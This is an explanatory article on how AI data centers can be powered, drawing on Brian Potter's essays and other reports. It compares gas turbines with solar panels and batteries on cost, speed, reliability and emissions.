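# Brian Potter on how to power AI data centers: gas, solar with batteries, and nuclear

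## What does an AI data center need from its power supply?

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses computers and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. AI companies train and run their models in data centers, the largest of which can now draw as much electricity as a city. Finding that electricity has become one of the main problems in building them. Options for new supply include natural gas turbines, solar panels with batteries, and nuclear reactors.

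Brian Potter has written about gas, solar with batteries, and nuclear power in separate pieces. He writes the newsletter *Construction Physics* and is a senior infrastructure fellow at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. According to the institute, he previously spent 15 years as a structural engineer and managed an engineering team at Katerra, a construction startup. His *How to Build an AI Data Center* (Institute for Progress, 2024) explains why AI needs so much power and what kind of power it needs.

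### How computing became a power problem

A server uses a few hundred watts, about a fifth as much as a hair dryer. A large data center holds tens of thousands of servers, stacked in cabinets called racks. All the power they draw turns into heat, and the cooling system uses more power to remove it. AI increases the demand for power because it requires so much arithmetic. Potter estimates that an iPhone 12 would have needed more than 60,000 years to train GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023.

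The chips that do this work also use an unusual amount of power for their size. In the early 2000s a rack might have used one kilowatt. By 2024 a typical rack used 5 to 10 kilowatts, a rack of Nvidia's H100 AI chips could use more than 40, and Nvidia's then-new GB200 NVL72 used 120. Conventional air cooling can handle perhaps 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack, so Potter expected AI data centers to switch to liquid cooling, and they have. The research group Epoch AI explains in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that designers accept the heat because chips exchange data faster when they are close together.

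The power use of whole sites also grew. Potter wrote in 2024 that nearly all data centers had used less than 10 megawatts a decade earlier, and that a large one now used 100 or more. He added that companies were planning campuses approaching a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists three such campuses near or above a gigawatt as of November 2026: New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts; Colossus 2, at 946; and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The campus figures are estimates of capacity, and a site may draw less at any given moment. Epoch expects about four in five of these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. They also exclude cooling,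 for which Epoch usually adds 20% at peak for a company like Amazon. That would bring New Carlisle to around 1,240 megawatts.

The ranking changes quickly. New Carlisle rose from 910 megawatts to its present figure only on October 19, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, as Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports, and Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should pass 2,200 megawatts in 2028.

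### Why demand is nearly constant

A data center's demand is large and "more or less constant," in Potter's words, which leaves a utility little room to shift it to quieter hours. Homes and offices, by contrast, use more electricity at some hours than at others, and a utility can plan around that. Potter concludes that data centers increase the need for *firm power*, meaning electricity available at any hour and in any weather.

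Outages are also expensive, costing tens of thousands of dollars a minute in some cases, according to the Institute for Progress essay. The industry grades data centers by reliability from Tier I to Tier IV, and most large American ones fall between Tier III and Tier IV. A Tier IV facility should in theory be up 99.995% of the time, which allows about 26 minutes of downtime a year, compared with almost nine hours at 99.9% ("three nines"). Potter notes that human error tends to keep facilities from reaching 99.995% in practice.

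The 99.995% figure describes the whole facility, including its diesel generators, batteries and duplicate power lines. The main power source can fail more often than that, provided the backup starts when it should and can run for long enough. Whether a source's *availability* (the share of time, or of demand, for which it supplies power) is high enough for a data center therefore depends on the backup.

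Newer evidence also suggests that demand is not constant from second to second. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, describes AI servers whose load repeatedly swings by more than half their rated capacity within a second. Demand may still look flat when averaged over a day, but an on-site power plant has to follow those swings or have batteries to absorb them. The agency thinks data centers worldwide could install 20 to 25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030.

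The load may not have to be so steady. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reports that data centers could free up 76 gigawatts of grid capacity in the United States if they cut their yearly consumption by 0.25% by partly shutting down when the grid is under most strain. That cut is equivalent to switching everything off for about 22 hours a year. Ostrovsky reasonably adds that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy. Still, the estimate suggests that much of the difficulty of powering data centers is limited to a small number of hours.

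### Why power became the constraint

In 2024 Potter described available power as "fast becoming the binding constraint" on data center construction, meaning that a lack of power would stop a project even if it had the money, land and chips. Nine of the top ten American utilities had named data centers as their main source of customer growth. In a survey, people in the industry ranked power availability and price as the top two factors in choosing a site. Singapore had paused new data centers between 2019 and 2022, and the Dublin area had a moratorium until 2028.

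Data centers cluster, so national averages understate their share of electricity use in some places. Potter wrote that they used almost 18% of Ireland's electricity and 24% of the electricity sold by Virginia's largest utility, when they used little more than 1% worldwide. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) gives higher shares of more than 20% for Ireland and more than a quarter for the state of Virginia, compared with about 5% for the United States and 1.5% for the world.

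Potter's main explanation is that data centers can be built faster than they can get power. He quotes an energy consultant who said that data centers take one to two years to build while "energy availability is three years to none." American utilities were adding very few transmission lines, and new power plants faced long waits in interconnection queues for permission to connect to the grid. Construction is still that fast at sites ten times larger. Epoch finds that the biggest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years. Access to power has not improved much. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that the surge of new projects is straining planning systems and delaying grid connections, while supplies of gas turbines and transformers have tightened.

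Data centers and the grid are mismatched in lifespan as well as speed. A utility expects a substation or transmission line to serve customers for decades, which may be far longer than a particular data center lasts. If the data center closes, or never grows to the size its owner promised, someone else has to pay for the equipment. The risk is real because, as the IEA points out, operators often ask for a bigger connection than they need at first and then fill the building with servers over time.

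Utilities have responded with minimum-purchase contracts. Potter mentions an Ohio power company that had proposed making data centers buy at least 90% of the electricity they request, so one that requested 100 megawatts and used 60 would still pay for 90. Duke Energy had also introduced a minimum purchase. Such terms make utilities more willing to build and make it expensive for developers to request power for projects that may never happen, but they don't shorten the time it takes to build a transmission line.

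### Would efficiency cancel the growth?

In 2024, skeptics had a reasonable case that worries about data centers' electricity use were overdone. American data centers doubled their electricity use between 2000 and 2007, then kept it flat for ten years while worldwide internet traffic grew more than twentyfold. The skeptics expected better chips and more efficient AI models to keep it flat again. Some forecasters, by contrast, predicted that data centers would use 20% of all electricity within a few years. Potter thought the outcome would probably be "somewhere in between."

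His main reason was that the earlier savings had come largely from cutting overhead, and there was less and less overhead left to cut. Engineers measure a data center's overhead by its power usage effectiveness, the total power it draws divided by the power that reaches the computers. The average for large data centers was about 2.5 in 2007, so every watt of computing needed another watt and a half for cooling and other equipment. By 2024 Google had reached 1.1. Going from 2.5 to 1.1 cuts the power needed for a given amount of computing by 56%, but going from there to 1.0, the lowest possible value, would cut the remaining power by only 9%.

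Potter also thought the 25-fold efficiency gain Nvidia claimed for its new system was far more than customers would see in practice, and he noted that many forecasts of power demand already allowed for better chips. Most importantly, internet traffic had taken about ten years to grow 20-fold, while the computation behind leading AI models was growing four- to sevenfold every year.

Events since then have gone against the skeptics, though they were right about efficiency. The energy used per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA. Yet data centers worldwide used 17% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, and those focused on AI used 50% more. *Half of all new electricity demand in the U.S. last year* (Bove, 2026) reports that data centers accounted for half of the growth in U.S. electricity demand in 2025. More people use AI, and newer uses such as video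 generation and AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text answer.

Forecasts for 2030 have risen accordingly, at least for the United States. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) forecasts that data centers will use 11.8% of American electricity by then, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, projects 9% to 17%, up from 4% to 5% today. Its projected demand is 60% higher than in EPRI's earlier scenarios. Worldwide, the IEA expects data centers to use about 3% of electricity, below the 4.5% that Potter quoted from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

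Potter deserves only modest credit for forecasting "somewhere in between," since that covers nearly every possible outcome. His reasoning has held up better. Two years later, Ostrovsky describes the same mechanism, in which larger models and new customers more than use up the continuing savings from better hardware and software.

### Building power plants on site

If the grid is too slow, a data center can generate its own electricity. This is called *behind-the-meter* generation, and the grid supplies little or none of the site's power. Potter's 2024 essay mentions it only briefly, as something builders were experimenting with. Tim Fist and Arnab Datta argued for it more strongly in the second and third parts of *Compute in America* (2024), the Institute for Progress series that Potter's essay opened. They asked how the United States could build 5-gigawatt AI data centers within five years,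 concluded that new power capacity was the main technological barrier, and called on-site generation the most viable way to overcome it.

Their proposals were mostly for the federal government. In a talk on the *Compute in America* series, Datta suggested faster federal energy loans, quicker environmental reviews, and reusing the grid connections of retiring coal plants. He also wanted the government to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets it give chosen orders priority, so that data centers could get turbines sooner.

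Many developers have since done the same. A study by the research firm Cleanview found that a third of planned data centers would generate power behind the meter, mostly with gas, according to E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. The figure covers plans, some of which will fail.

### Comparing the costs of power plants

Comparisons of gas, solar and nuclear power use units that are easy to confuse. A *megawatt* measures how fast energy is produced or used, and a *megawatt-hour* is the amount of energy that one megawatt supplies in an hour. A data center that draws a steady 100 megawatts uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day and 876,000 a year.

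A power plant's *capacity factor* is its actual yearly output divided by what it would produce running at full power all year. Potter gives an average of about 23% for large American solar plants, in a solar essay excerpted in Isegoria's *Dealing with intermittency requires both increasing the power produced by our panels* (2025). At that rate, about 435 megawatts of panels would produce as much energy in a year as a data center drawing a steady 100 megawatts uses. Supplying firm power is much harder than matching that yearly total, because the panels produce nothing at night.

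Two common measures of cost need similar care, and Potter flags both in the footnotes to the Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). *Overnight cost* is what a plant would cost if its builders could finish it instantly and pay no interest. Leaving out interest makes slow projects look cheaper relative to fast ones. If a builder borrows at 7% and spends the money evenly over the construction period, for example, interest adds about 7% to the cost of a two-year project and about 43% to that of a ten-year one. Potter notes that comparisons of overnight cost therefore favor nuclear plants, which reliably take longer to build than other kinds.

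*Levelized cost* divides a plant's lifetime costs by its lifetime output, with both discounted to the present, to give a single price per megawatt-hour. Potter objects that it ignores when the plant produces its power. Electricity is often cheap at night and very expensive when demand is unexpectedly high. On a sunny or windy day, solar and wind farms can produce so much that the price drops below zero. Two plants with the same levelized cost may therefore supply power at quite different times, which matters especially to a customer who needs it around the clock.

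For rough comparisons, one formula turns a construction cost into a cost per unit of electricity:

capital cost per megawatt-hour = (dollars per kilowatt × yearly capital charge) ÷ (8.76 × capacity factor)

The yearly capital charge is the share of the construction cost that the owner has to recover each year to repay lenders and investors. The 8.76 is the number of megawatt-hours that one kilowatt of capacity produces if it runs for all 8,760 hours of a year. If a plant costs $1,000 per kilowatt and has a 10% capital charge and a 90% capacity factor, the owner must recover $100 a year per kilowatt from 7.88 megawatt-hours, or about $13 per megawatt-hour. At solar's 23% capacity factor, the same construction cost would come to about $50 per megawatt-hour.

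The 10% is only an example. The real charge depends on interest rates, how long the plant lasts and how risky its lenders think it is. The formula also leaves out fuel, operation and maintenance costs, which matter more for some plants than others. Potter reports that construction makes up 60% to 80% of the cost of nuclear electricity, while fuel alone can make up as much as 70% of the cost of electricity from a gas plant.

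## How quickly and cheaply can gas turbines supply it?

Gas turbines became the standard new power plant in the United States partly because they were cheap and quick to build. Potter makes this point in a 2023 history of the technology, which skybrian excerpts in *How the gas turbine conquered the electric power industry*. Low construction costs and short schedules kept financing costs down. That appealed to private companies, which had a market because a 1978 law had required utilities to buy their power. By 1992 gas turbines produced 44% of the electricity that non-utility companies supplied.

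Large gas plants have since lost much of both advantages. Data center developers who build their own power supply still rely mainly on gas, but they mostly buy smaller, less efficient machines that can be delivered sooner.

### From jet engines to power plants

A gas turbine compresses air, mixes it with fuel and burns the mixture. The hot exhaust spins a turbine, which drives both the compressor and an electric generator. The compressor takes about half of the energy the turbine extracts, according to a Potter essay excerpted in Isegoria's *Why it's so hard to build a jet engine* (2025), so small losses in the compressor leave much less energy for the generator. One turbine from the early 1900s turned only 2% to 3% of its fuel's energy into useful work, about an eighth of the efficiency of piston engines at the time.

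Efficient turbines also have to run very hot, so their blades must withstand the heat. Jet engine makers developed the necessary alloys, and power plants later adopted them. Potter concludes in Slackfeed's *How the Gas Turbine Conquered the Electric Power Industry* (2024) that a technology can need decades of funding before it pays off, and that markets struggle to provide that funding when something better is already on sale.

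Utilities began buying gas turbines in large numbers after the 1965 blackout in the northeastern United States, because turbines need little power to start and can help restart the grid after an outage. American gas turbine capacity grew 70-fold between 1963 and 1975. The 1973 oil embargo sharply raised gas prices, and a 1978 law banned new gas plants. The country added no net gas turbine capacity between 1975 and 1985.

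### Types of gas generator

The simplest gas plants release their hot exhaust into the air. A *combined-cycle* plant uses the exhaust to boil water, and the steam drives a second turbine. This makes the plant 50% to 80% more efficient than a simple turbine, according to *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, a SemiAnalysis guide (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025). The best plants convert more than 60% of the fuel's energy into electricity. The extra equipment makes combined-cycle plants slower to build and start.

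An *aeroderivative* turbine is essentially a jet engine fixed to the ground and attached to a generator. Industrial turbines are simpler machines designed for use on land, with lower temperatures, lower maintenance costs and lower efficiency. Piston generators work like car engines, although an 11-megawatt model can be more than 45 feet long. They waste less fuel than turbines when running at 50% to 80% of full power. Pandey and colleagues give these typical figures:

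| Type | Size of one unit | Installation after delivery | Cold start to full power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | 2–4 weeks | 5–10 minutes |
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | Weeks for small units | About 20 minutes |
| Piston engine | 3–20 MW | Weeks for small units, up to 10 months for large ones | About 10 minutes |
| Large combined-cycle plant | Hundreds of MW or more | About 2 years | 30 minutes or more |

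Small units also make it easier to keep the power on when a machine fails. To supply 200 megawatts without the grid, a developer might install nine 30-megawatt turbines, run seven, keep one ready in case of a failure and leave one free for maintenance. A single large turbine would need a second large turbine as backup. But having more units means more maintenance. If each engine needs a service every 2,000 hours, a site with 500 engines has to do about 40 services a week.

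### The turbine shortage

Noble, who manages gas turbine research at EPRI, writes that a company that ordered a gas turbine in 2026 would on average wait until 2031 to run it. Large turbines take more than five years to arrive, and smaller ones take 18 to 36 months. Customers worldwide ordered 100 gigawatts of turbines in 2025, up from 58 gigawatts the year before. IEEFA's *The Misguided Stampede To Build Gas Power Plants* (2026), a report critical of gas, finds that the main manufacturers have essentially sold out of combined-cycle turbines through 2030.

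The hardest parts to make are the blades and other castings in the hottest section of the gas turbine. Potter's jet engine essay explains that the fuel burns at around 3,000°F or more, nearly double the melting point of the turbine's materials, so the blades need elaborate internal cooling channels. Manufacturers often grow each blade as a single metal crystal, because the boundaries between crystals are weak points. According to Pandey and colleagues, four Western firms dominate this work, and they also supply jet engine makers. Noble warns that bringing in new suppliers too quickly could reduce quality and shorten the life of the parts.

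Manufacturers also have reason to fear overbuilding. General Electric shipped more than 60 gigawatts of turbines in 2001, during a boom in power plant construction, but fewer than 10 a year between 2017 and 2022. GridLab (2026) notes that as recently as 2022, forecasters expected turbine prices to fall by 5% to 10%. GE Vernova, which took over General Electric's turbine business, now plans to produce 24 gigawatts a year, which would only return output to roughly its level of a decade ago.

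Some evidence suggests that the shortage has stopped getting worse. In Latitude Media's *The gas turbine crunch*, the analyst Anthony Brough predicts that waiting times won't grow much longer, because manufacturers are working hard to shorten them. Patel (2026), in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*, reports that the manufacturer Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American market and that its three largest rivals are expanding production. The supply of smaller machines has improved more clearly. Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, report that SemiAnalysis now counts 22 manufacturers with large orders from off-grid data centers, up from 12 a year earlier. Some turbines from failed projects are also coming up for resale.

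More turbines would not remove every delay, because gas pipelines can take longer to develop than the power plants they serve (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2025). Potter (2026) reports in *Reading List 09/19/2026* that demand from data centers has also pushed the wait for steel to 55 weeks and helped raise its price by 25% in a year.

### What the electricity costs

Noble, citing EPRI research, says the average price of a gas turbine rose from about $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months, but those figures look more like the price of a finished plant. In December 2025, Pandey and colleagues put the full cost of smaller turbine and engine plants at $1,500 to $2,000 per kilowatt. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that an off-grid power plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computers. One such site in Texas has 2.3 gigawatts of generators for 1.4 gigawatts of computers, and at that ratio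 their estimate is about $3,000 per kilowatt of generators.

With a 10% yearly charge and a 90% capacity factor, the capital-cost formula converts $3,000 per kilowatt to about $38 per megawatt-hour. A combined-cycle plant also burns 6 to 7 million British thermal units (Btu, the gas trade's usual measure of heat) of gas per megawatt-hour. At an illustrative gas price of $4 per million Btu, fuel adds about $26, for a total of $64 before maintenance.

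These numbers change the usual picture of gas plants as cheap to build and expensive to run. If the plant in this example cost $1,000 per kilowatt to build, fuel would make up two-thirds of the cost of its power, close to Potter's maximum of 70%. At $3,000, fuel makes up only about 40%. Doubling gas prices would still add $26 to the cost of each megawatt-hour.

An off-grid data center is likely to pay more, because it needs spare generators and its generators are usually less efficient. A site with 286 megawatts of generators serving a steady 200-megawatt load uses only 70% of its capacity on average. At that rate, the $3,000 comes to $49 per megawatt-hour. Fuel for a simple turbine would add roughly $43, for a total of about $92.

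One advantage of high fuel costs is that turning the plant down saves money. Potter explains in the Institute for Progress essay on nuclear costs that grid operators generally start the plants with the lowest running costs first and also consider how easily each can change its output. A data center with a constant load gets little from this flexibility at first, but the flexibility becomes more useful if the site later connects to the grid and keeps its generators as backup.

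### Why developers accept expensive power

Electricity costs an AI data center a small fraction of what it earns. In September 2025, Microsoft agreed to pay the cloud company Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 megawatts of computing in Vineland, New Jersey. Thomas calculates in *Bypassing the Grid* that this comes to $11.6 million per megawatt per year. Supplying one megawatt all year at $92 per megawatt-hour costs about $0.8 million, or 7% of that revenue. Electricity for cooling would raise the share somewhat.

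Delay costs much more than inefficient power. Pandey and colleagues estimate that opening a 200-megawatt data center six months early brings in $1 billion to $1.2 billion in revenue. Paying an extra $50 per megawatt-hour during those six months would cost about $44 million. Much of the revenue isn't profit, because the owner also has to pay for chips and buildings, but the gap is wide enough to explain the rush for whatever generators are available.

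Holbrook and colleagues give a much higher figure of $100 billion per gigawatt per year, or $100 million per megawatt. Their figure is what an AI company can charge customers for using its models, whereas the Nebius figure is the rent for the computers. The Nebius figure is the safer guide to what a data center developer can afford because it comes from a signed contract.

### How much is actually running?

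Most of the gas plants planned for data centers have not been built yet. Thomas, who runs Cleanview, found 59 American data center projects planning about 90 gigawatts of their own generation, most of it gas. By mid-2026 only four were producing power, about 2 gigawatts in total. Developers had permits for another 36% of the planned capacity and had begun building 1.2%. The remaining 60% had only been announced. Thomas expects around 3 gigawatts to be operating by the end of 2026, and between 5 and 13 gigawatts a year later.

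Holbrook and colleagues give a more optimistic figure of 75 gigawatts, which counts binding equipment orders for AI data centers that plan to generate their own power. Firm orders are better evidence than press releases, but the new resale market shows that some of the equipment will never reach its intended site. Demand is unlikely to be the problem. Wilden (2026) reports in *AI data center growth could force US utilities to rethink generation plans* that Bank of America analysts expect data centers to need over 100 gigawatts more than utilities plan to add through 2030.

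Three-quarters of the operating capacity belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, at its Colossus sites around Memphis, Tennessee. xAI began bringing in truck-mounted gas generators in June 2024 and switched on its first group of AI chips by early September. It also rented 16-megawatt turbines, which avoided the wait for new ones. Large batteries absorb sudden swings in demand. By mid-2026 xAI had 1,498 megawatts of gas turbines running.

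The xAI example shows that gas can supply power very quickly when a developer finds equipment to rent and accepts lower reliability at first. This approach suits training a model, because engineers save its progress regularly and can resume after an outage. Interruptions are a bigger problem for a data center that answers customers' requests. According to Holbrook and colleagues, developers of some off-grid projects aim for 99% or 99.9% availability at first, then expect a grid connection to raise it to 99.9% or 99.99%.

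### Permits and pollution

xAI also gained time through its choice of location. The Colossus 2 data center is in Tennessee, but its power plant is across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi let the turbines run for up to 12 months as temporary equipment without an air permit, and opponents are challenging that exemption in federal court. In March 2026 the state's permit board approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and 1.2 gigawatts of capacity.

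Other developers have had more trouble getting air permits. Federal rules require a lengthy review if a simple-cycle plant could emit more than 250 tons of a single pollutant in a year. The more efficient combined-cycle plants have a lower limit of 100 tons because regulators class them as steam plants. At Vineland, the site of the Nebius deal, seven of the nine planned batches of computing depend on a gas plant whose developer has struggled to get an air permit.

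The main local concern is nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. Oracle responded to opposition at Project Jupiter, its data center in New Mexico, partly by replacing the planned turbines with *fuel cells*, which produce electricity from gas without burning it. Thomas reports that fuel cells emit about 92% less nitrogen oxide than turbines, but they cost $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt by SemiAnalysis's figures. They still need gas, and New Mexico has blocked a pipeline that would have supplied the site.

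Fuel cells emit carbon dioxide too, at about the same rate as a combined-cycle plant. Burning gas releases roughly 53 kilograms of carbon dioxide per million Btu. A gigawatt of combined-cycle power running all year would therefore emit about 3 million metric tons, and simple turbines producing the same output would emit about 5 million.

Developers often promise that cleaner power will come later. Project Jupiter has committed to 500 megawatts of renewable power by 2028 and another 500 by 2032. Fermi America, a developer in Texas, plans four nuclear reactors, but Thomas found that its first 2 gigawatts would come entirely from gas.

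## Can solar panels and batteries do it alone?

Solar panels need no turbine, pipeline or fuel, so developers who use them avoid most of the delays that now hold up gas plants. They are also cheap. In *Understanding Solar Energy* (2025), which Isegoria excerpts, Potter writes that the cost of solar power has fallen by a factor of nearly 10,000 since the 1950s. Annual solar output worldwide grew from 100 to 1,000 terawatt-hours (millions of megawatt-hours) in eight years. Nuclear power took 12 years to grow that much, and gas took 28.

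Panels and batteries can supply most of a data center's electricity at a price an AI company can afford. Supplying all of it costs far more, and a backup generator can usually cover the last few percent for less.

### From a simple sum to a house in Atlanta

Jason Crawford, who writes the blog The Roots of Progress, starts *How much does it cost to back up solar with batteries?* by working out how to supply one steady megawatt. American solar plants average about a quarter of their full power, so a developer might install 4 megawatts of panels and 18 megawatt-hours of batteries. During six hours of sunshine, 1 megawatt goes straight to the customer and the other 3 charge the batteries, which then supply the remaining 18 hours.

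That works only if every day is average. Winter days are shorter and, as Potter points out, often cloudier. A system that just keeps up in March falls behind in December, and several cloudy days in a row drain the batteries. The owner can buy more batteries to last through those days, or more panels to produce enough power even in weak sunlight.

Potter modeled this for a house in Atlanta. Supplying over 99% of its electricity took 42 kilowatts of panels, around four times the house's peak demand, and 80 kilowatt-hours of batteries, roughly 40% more than a base Tesla Model 3 holds. At the national average capacity factor of 23%, those panels would produce about 85,000 kilowatt-hours a year. A typical American home uses a small fraction of that, so most of the output would go to waste.

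The first two columns below give Potter's results, as Crawford and Isegoria report them. The last column, calculated from the first two, gives the cost of each kilowatt-hour that the system adds over the row above.

| Share of demand supplied | Average cost per kWh | Cost of each extra kWh |
|---|---|---|
| About 25% (no batteries) | 5.7¢ | – |
| 50% | 13¢ | 20¢ |
| 70% | 16¢ | 24¢ |
| 80% | 19¢ | 40¢ |
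| 90% | 25¢ | 73¢ |
| 99% | 40¢ | $1.90 |

Suppose the house uses 100 kilowatt-hours. A system that supplies 90 of them at 25 cents each costs $22.50, and one that supplies 99 at 40 cents each costs $39.60. The nine extra kilowatt-hours therefore cost $17.10, or $1.90 each.

They cost so much because the last panels and batteries added are rarely needed. The first battery charges and discharges almost every day, but the last one may help only during a few bad weeks each winter, even though it costs just as much to buy.

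Even 99% reliability is poor by grid standards. Crawford puts the American grid at about 99.9% and the grids of Germany, Japan and Singapore closer to 99.999%. He can only guess how much 99.9% would cost with solar, because Potter's figures stop at 99%, where the cost is still rising steeply. One percent of a year is about 88 hours, and a solar system is likely to lose many of those hours during long stretches of bad weather.

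### Why a backup generator is attractive

A generator has the opposite costs. It burns expensive fuel when it runs, but it can run for as long as the clouds last.

If panels and batteries supply 90% of a steady load and a gas generator supplies the rest, each kilowatt of generator produces 876 kilowatt-hours a year. At $2,000 per kilowatt, the top of the range that Pandey and colleagues gave for small gas plants, and a 10% yearly charge, the generator costs about 23 cents per kilowatt-hour. Fuel for a simple turbine adds about 4 cents if gas costs $4 per million Btu. The 27-cent total leaves out maintenance and spare units, but it is far below $1.90. At Potter's prices, the whole system would average about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour and keep running through the winter, while panels and batteries alone would cost 40 cents and still fail 1% of the time.

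The generator has to be large enough for the entire load, since the batteries may be empty when it starts. The developer therefore still has to buy gas equipment, though it can be inefficient because it runs so little. Data centers also commonly buy diesel generators for emergencies, and these could provide much of the backup if regulators let the owner run them for longer.

### How different is a data center in the desert?

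Potter's model in effect combines a household's demand with a power plant's prices. Its starting price of 5.7 cents is in the middle of the range for utility-scale solar, and Potter puts the cost of American solar at slightly more than $1,000 per kilowatt. The model's battery prices may be too high. One reader objected in an online discussion of *Understanding Solar Energy* that they were badly out of date, and that current and near-term prices were about half that.

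The desert is also sunnier. Solar panels in West Texas have a capacity factor of about 28%, nearly a quarter higher than the national average. Carbon Brief's *How solar panels and batteries can now run close to 24/365* lists Moro Hub, a 100-megawatt data center in the United Arab Emirates, as the world's largest powered entirely by solar, though "entirely" may only mean that solar output matches its consumption over a year.

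A data center's flat demand has no evening peak, but it stays at full power through the longest nights of the year. Crawford notes that demand at night and in winter requires more panels and batteries. National modeling suggests that the cost stays high. *Technoeconomic Analysis of Microgrids for AI Data Centers* compares ways to power data centers across the continental United States. It finds that keeping the whole system on direct current, which panels and batteries already use, saves 17%, or 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, by eliminating inverters and improving efficiency. This implies a cost of about 41 cents with conventional equipment and 34 cents with direct current. The average includes cloudy regions, so power should cost less at a desert site.

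The biggest difference is how much an hour of operation is worth. Casey Handmer, whose company Terraform Industries makes methane with solar power, argues that the right amount of battery storage depends on the price of the equipment being powered. If the equipment costs less than about $1 per watt of power it uses, the owner should buy few or no batteries and run the equipment for part of the day. More expensive equipment should run almost all the time. Handmer estimates that an AI data center costs around $50 per watt, while panels and batteries that could run it around the clock cost less than $4 per watt.

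Handmer is right that idle chips are expensive, but batteries may still be the wrong way to keep the computers running for the last few percent of hours. Microsoft's contract with Nebius comes to about $1.32 in rent for every kilowatt-hour the computers use. At Potter's prices, a developer earning that rent should pay 73 cents per extra kilowatt-hour to go from 80% to 90%. Paying $1.90 to go from 90% to 99% would lose money, while a generator at 27 cents would clearly be worth running. Sunnier weather and cheaper batteries would change the point at which a generator becomes the better choice, perhaps by a lot.

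### Two estimates for the Southwest

In *Fast, scalable, clean, and cheap enough* (2024), Baranko, Campbell, Hausfather and colleagues modeled thousands of off-grid *microgrids* (small self-contained power systems) that combined solar panels, batteries and backup gas generators. They chose data centers with flexible reliability needs and sites in the American Southwest, where they found room for more than 1,200 gigawatts of data centers.

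*Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*, their summary in North American Clean Energy, says that a system with 90% solar power would cost $23 per megawatt-hour more than gas alone. A system with 44% solar would cost nearly the same as gas alone. The 90% system would avoid carbon dioxide emissions at a cost of about $50 a ton, which the authors say is similar to what large technology companies already pay for carbon offsets. One author develops projects for a microgrid company, so the study is partly an argument for a product.

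The results are plausible, though. Once a site has generators for its whole load, extra solar power saves only fuel, which costs about $43 per megawatt-hour for a simple turbine at the same $4 gas price. Solar panels in West Texas can produce power for about $45 per megawatt-hour at a 10% yearly charge, so daytime solar comes close to paying for itself. Storing power for the night increases the premium because it adds the cost of batteries.

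The study estimated that a large microgrid would take around two years to build, with one to two years for land and permits and another one to two for construction. Unless those stages overlap, they add up to two to four years, so the estimate is at the fast end. The authors later wrote that 12 to 18 months was possible with streamlined approvals and parallel work, compared with at least three years for a new gas plant. They also acknowledged that nobody had built such a system at large scale, which makes it harder to finance.

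S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) makes solar look much worse. It compares two ways to supply a hypothetical 627-megawatt data center in West Texas from 2028, with all costs in 2028 dollars:

| | Combined-cycle gas plant | Solar and batteries |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 627 MW | 2,705 MW of panels, 903 MW of ten-hour batteries |
| Construction cost per kW | $2,293 | $1,118 for panels, $2,103 for batteries |
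| Cost over 20 years | $2.9 billion | $6.2 billion |
| Levelized cost per MWh | $61 | $130 |

The solar premium is $69 per megawatt-hour, three times the premium in the microgrid study. Much of the gap arises because S&P Global replaces the gas plant completely with panels and batteries, while Baranko and colleagues keep the generators and use solar mainly to save fuel.

Some of S&P Global's other assumptions put solar at a disadvantage. It assumes that all the solar power passes through batteries that lose 20% of it, although a data center could use much of the daytime output directly. It leaves out tax credits, and it assumes that a combined-cycle plant can be ready by 2028, although manufacturers have nearly sold out of the turbines through 2030. A solar plant that costs twice as much may still be the better purchase if the gas plant is finished years late.

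S&P Global's estimate also makes solar look better by sizing the system for average conditions, including the average output on the weakest day of the year. S&P Global acknowledges that the system would fall short during several dark days in a row or when snow stays on the panels. The batteries hold about 14 hours of the data center's demand. This sizing helps explain why S&P Global's system costs 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, while Potter's 99% system costs 40 cents.

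The gas plant can't supply constant power on its own either. S&P Global estimates that a single plant would be down unexpectedly 2% of the time and for maintenance another 7%, which adds up to almost 33 days a year. Both designs need backup, which neither price includes. S&P Global suggests that a smaller gas turbine combined with a large amount of solar and storage may be a better balance than either design.

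### Cheaper batteries and longer storage

The batteries in S&P Global's design cost about $1.9 billion and the panels $3 billion. Halving the price of the batteries would cut the 20-year cost from $6.2 billion to roughly $5.3 billion, still far above the $2.9 billion for gas.

Cheaper panels have a similar limit, since solar cells now make up less than a third of the cost of a complete system, according to Potter. Crawford makes the same point about the panels and infers that mounting, labor and other equipment will increasingly determine the price. Potter mentions two ways to cut these other costs, laying panels on the ground without racks and installing them with robots. The Roots of Progress tentatively concludes that solar and batteries will suit uses that can tolerate interruptions, and will work as part of a grid, but won't supply a whole grid in the foreseeable future.

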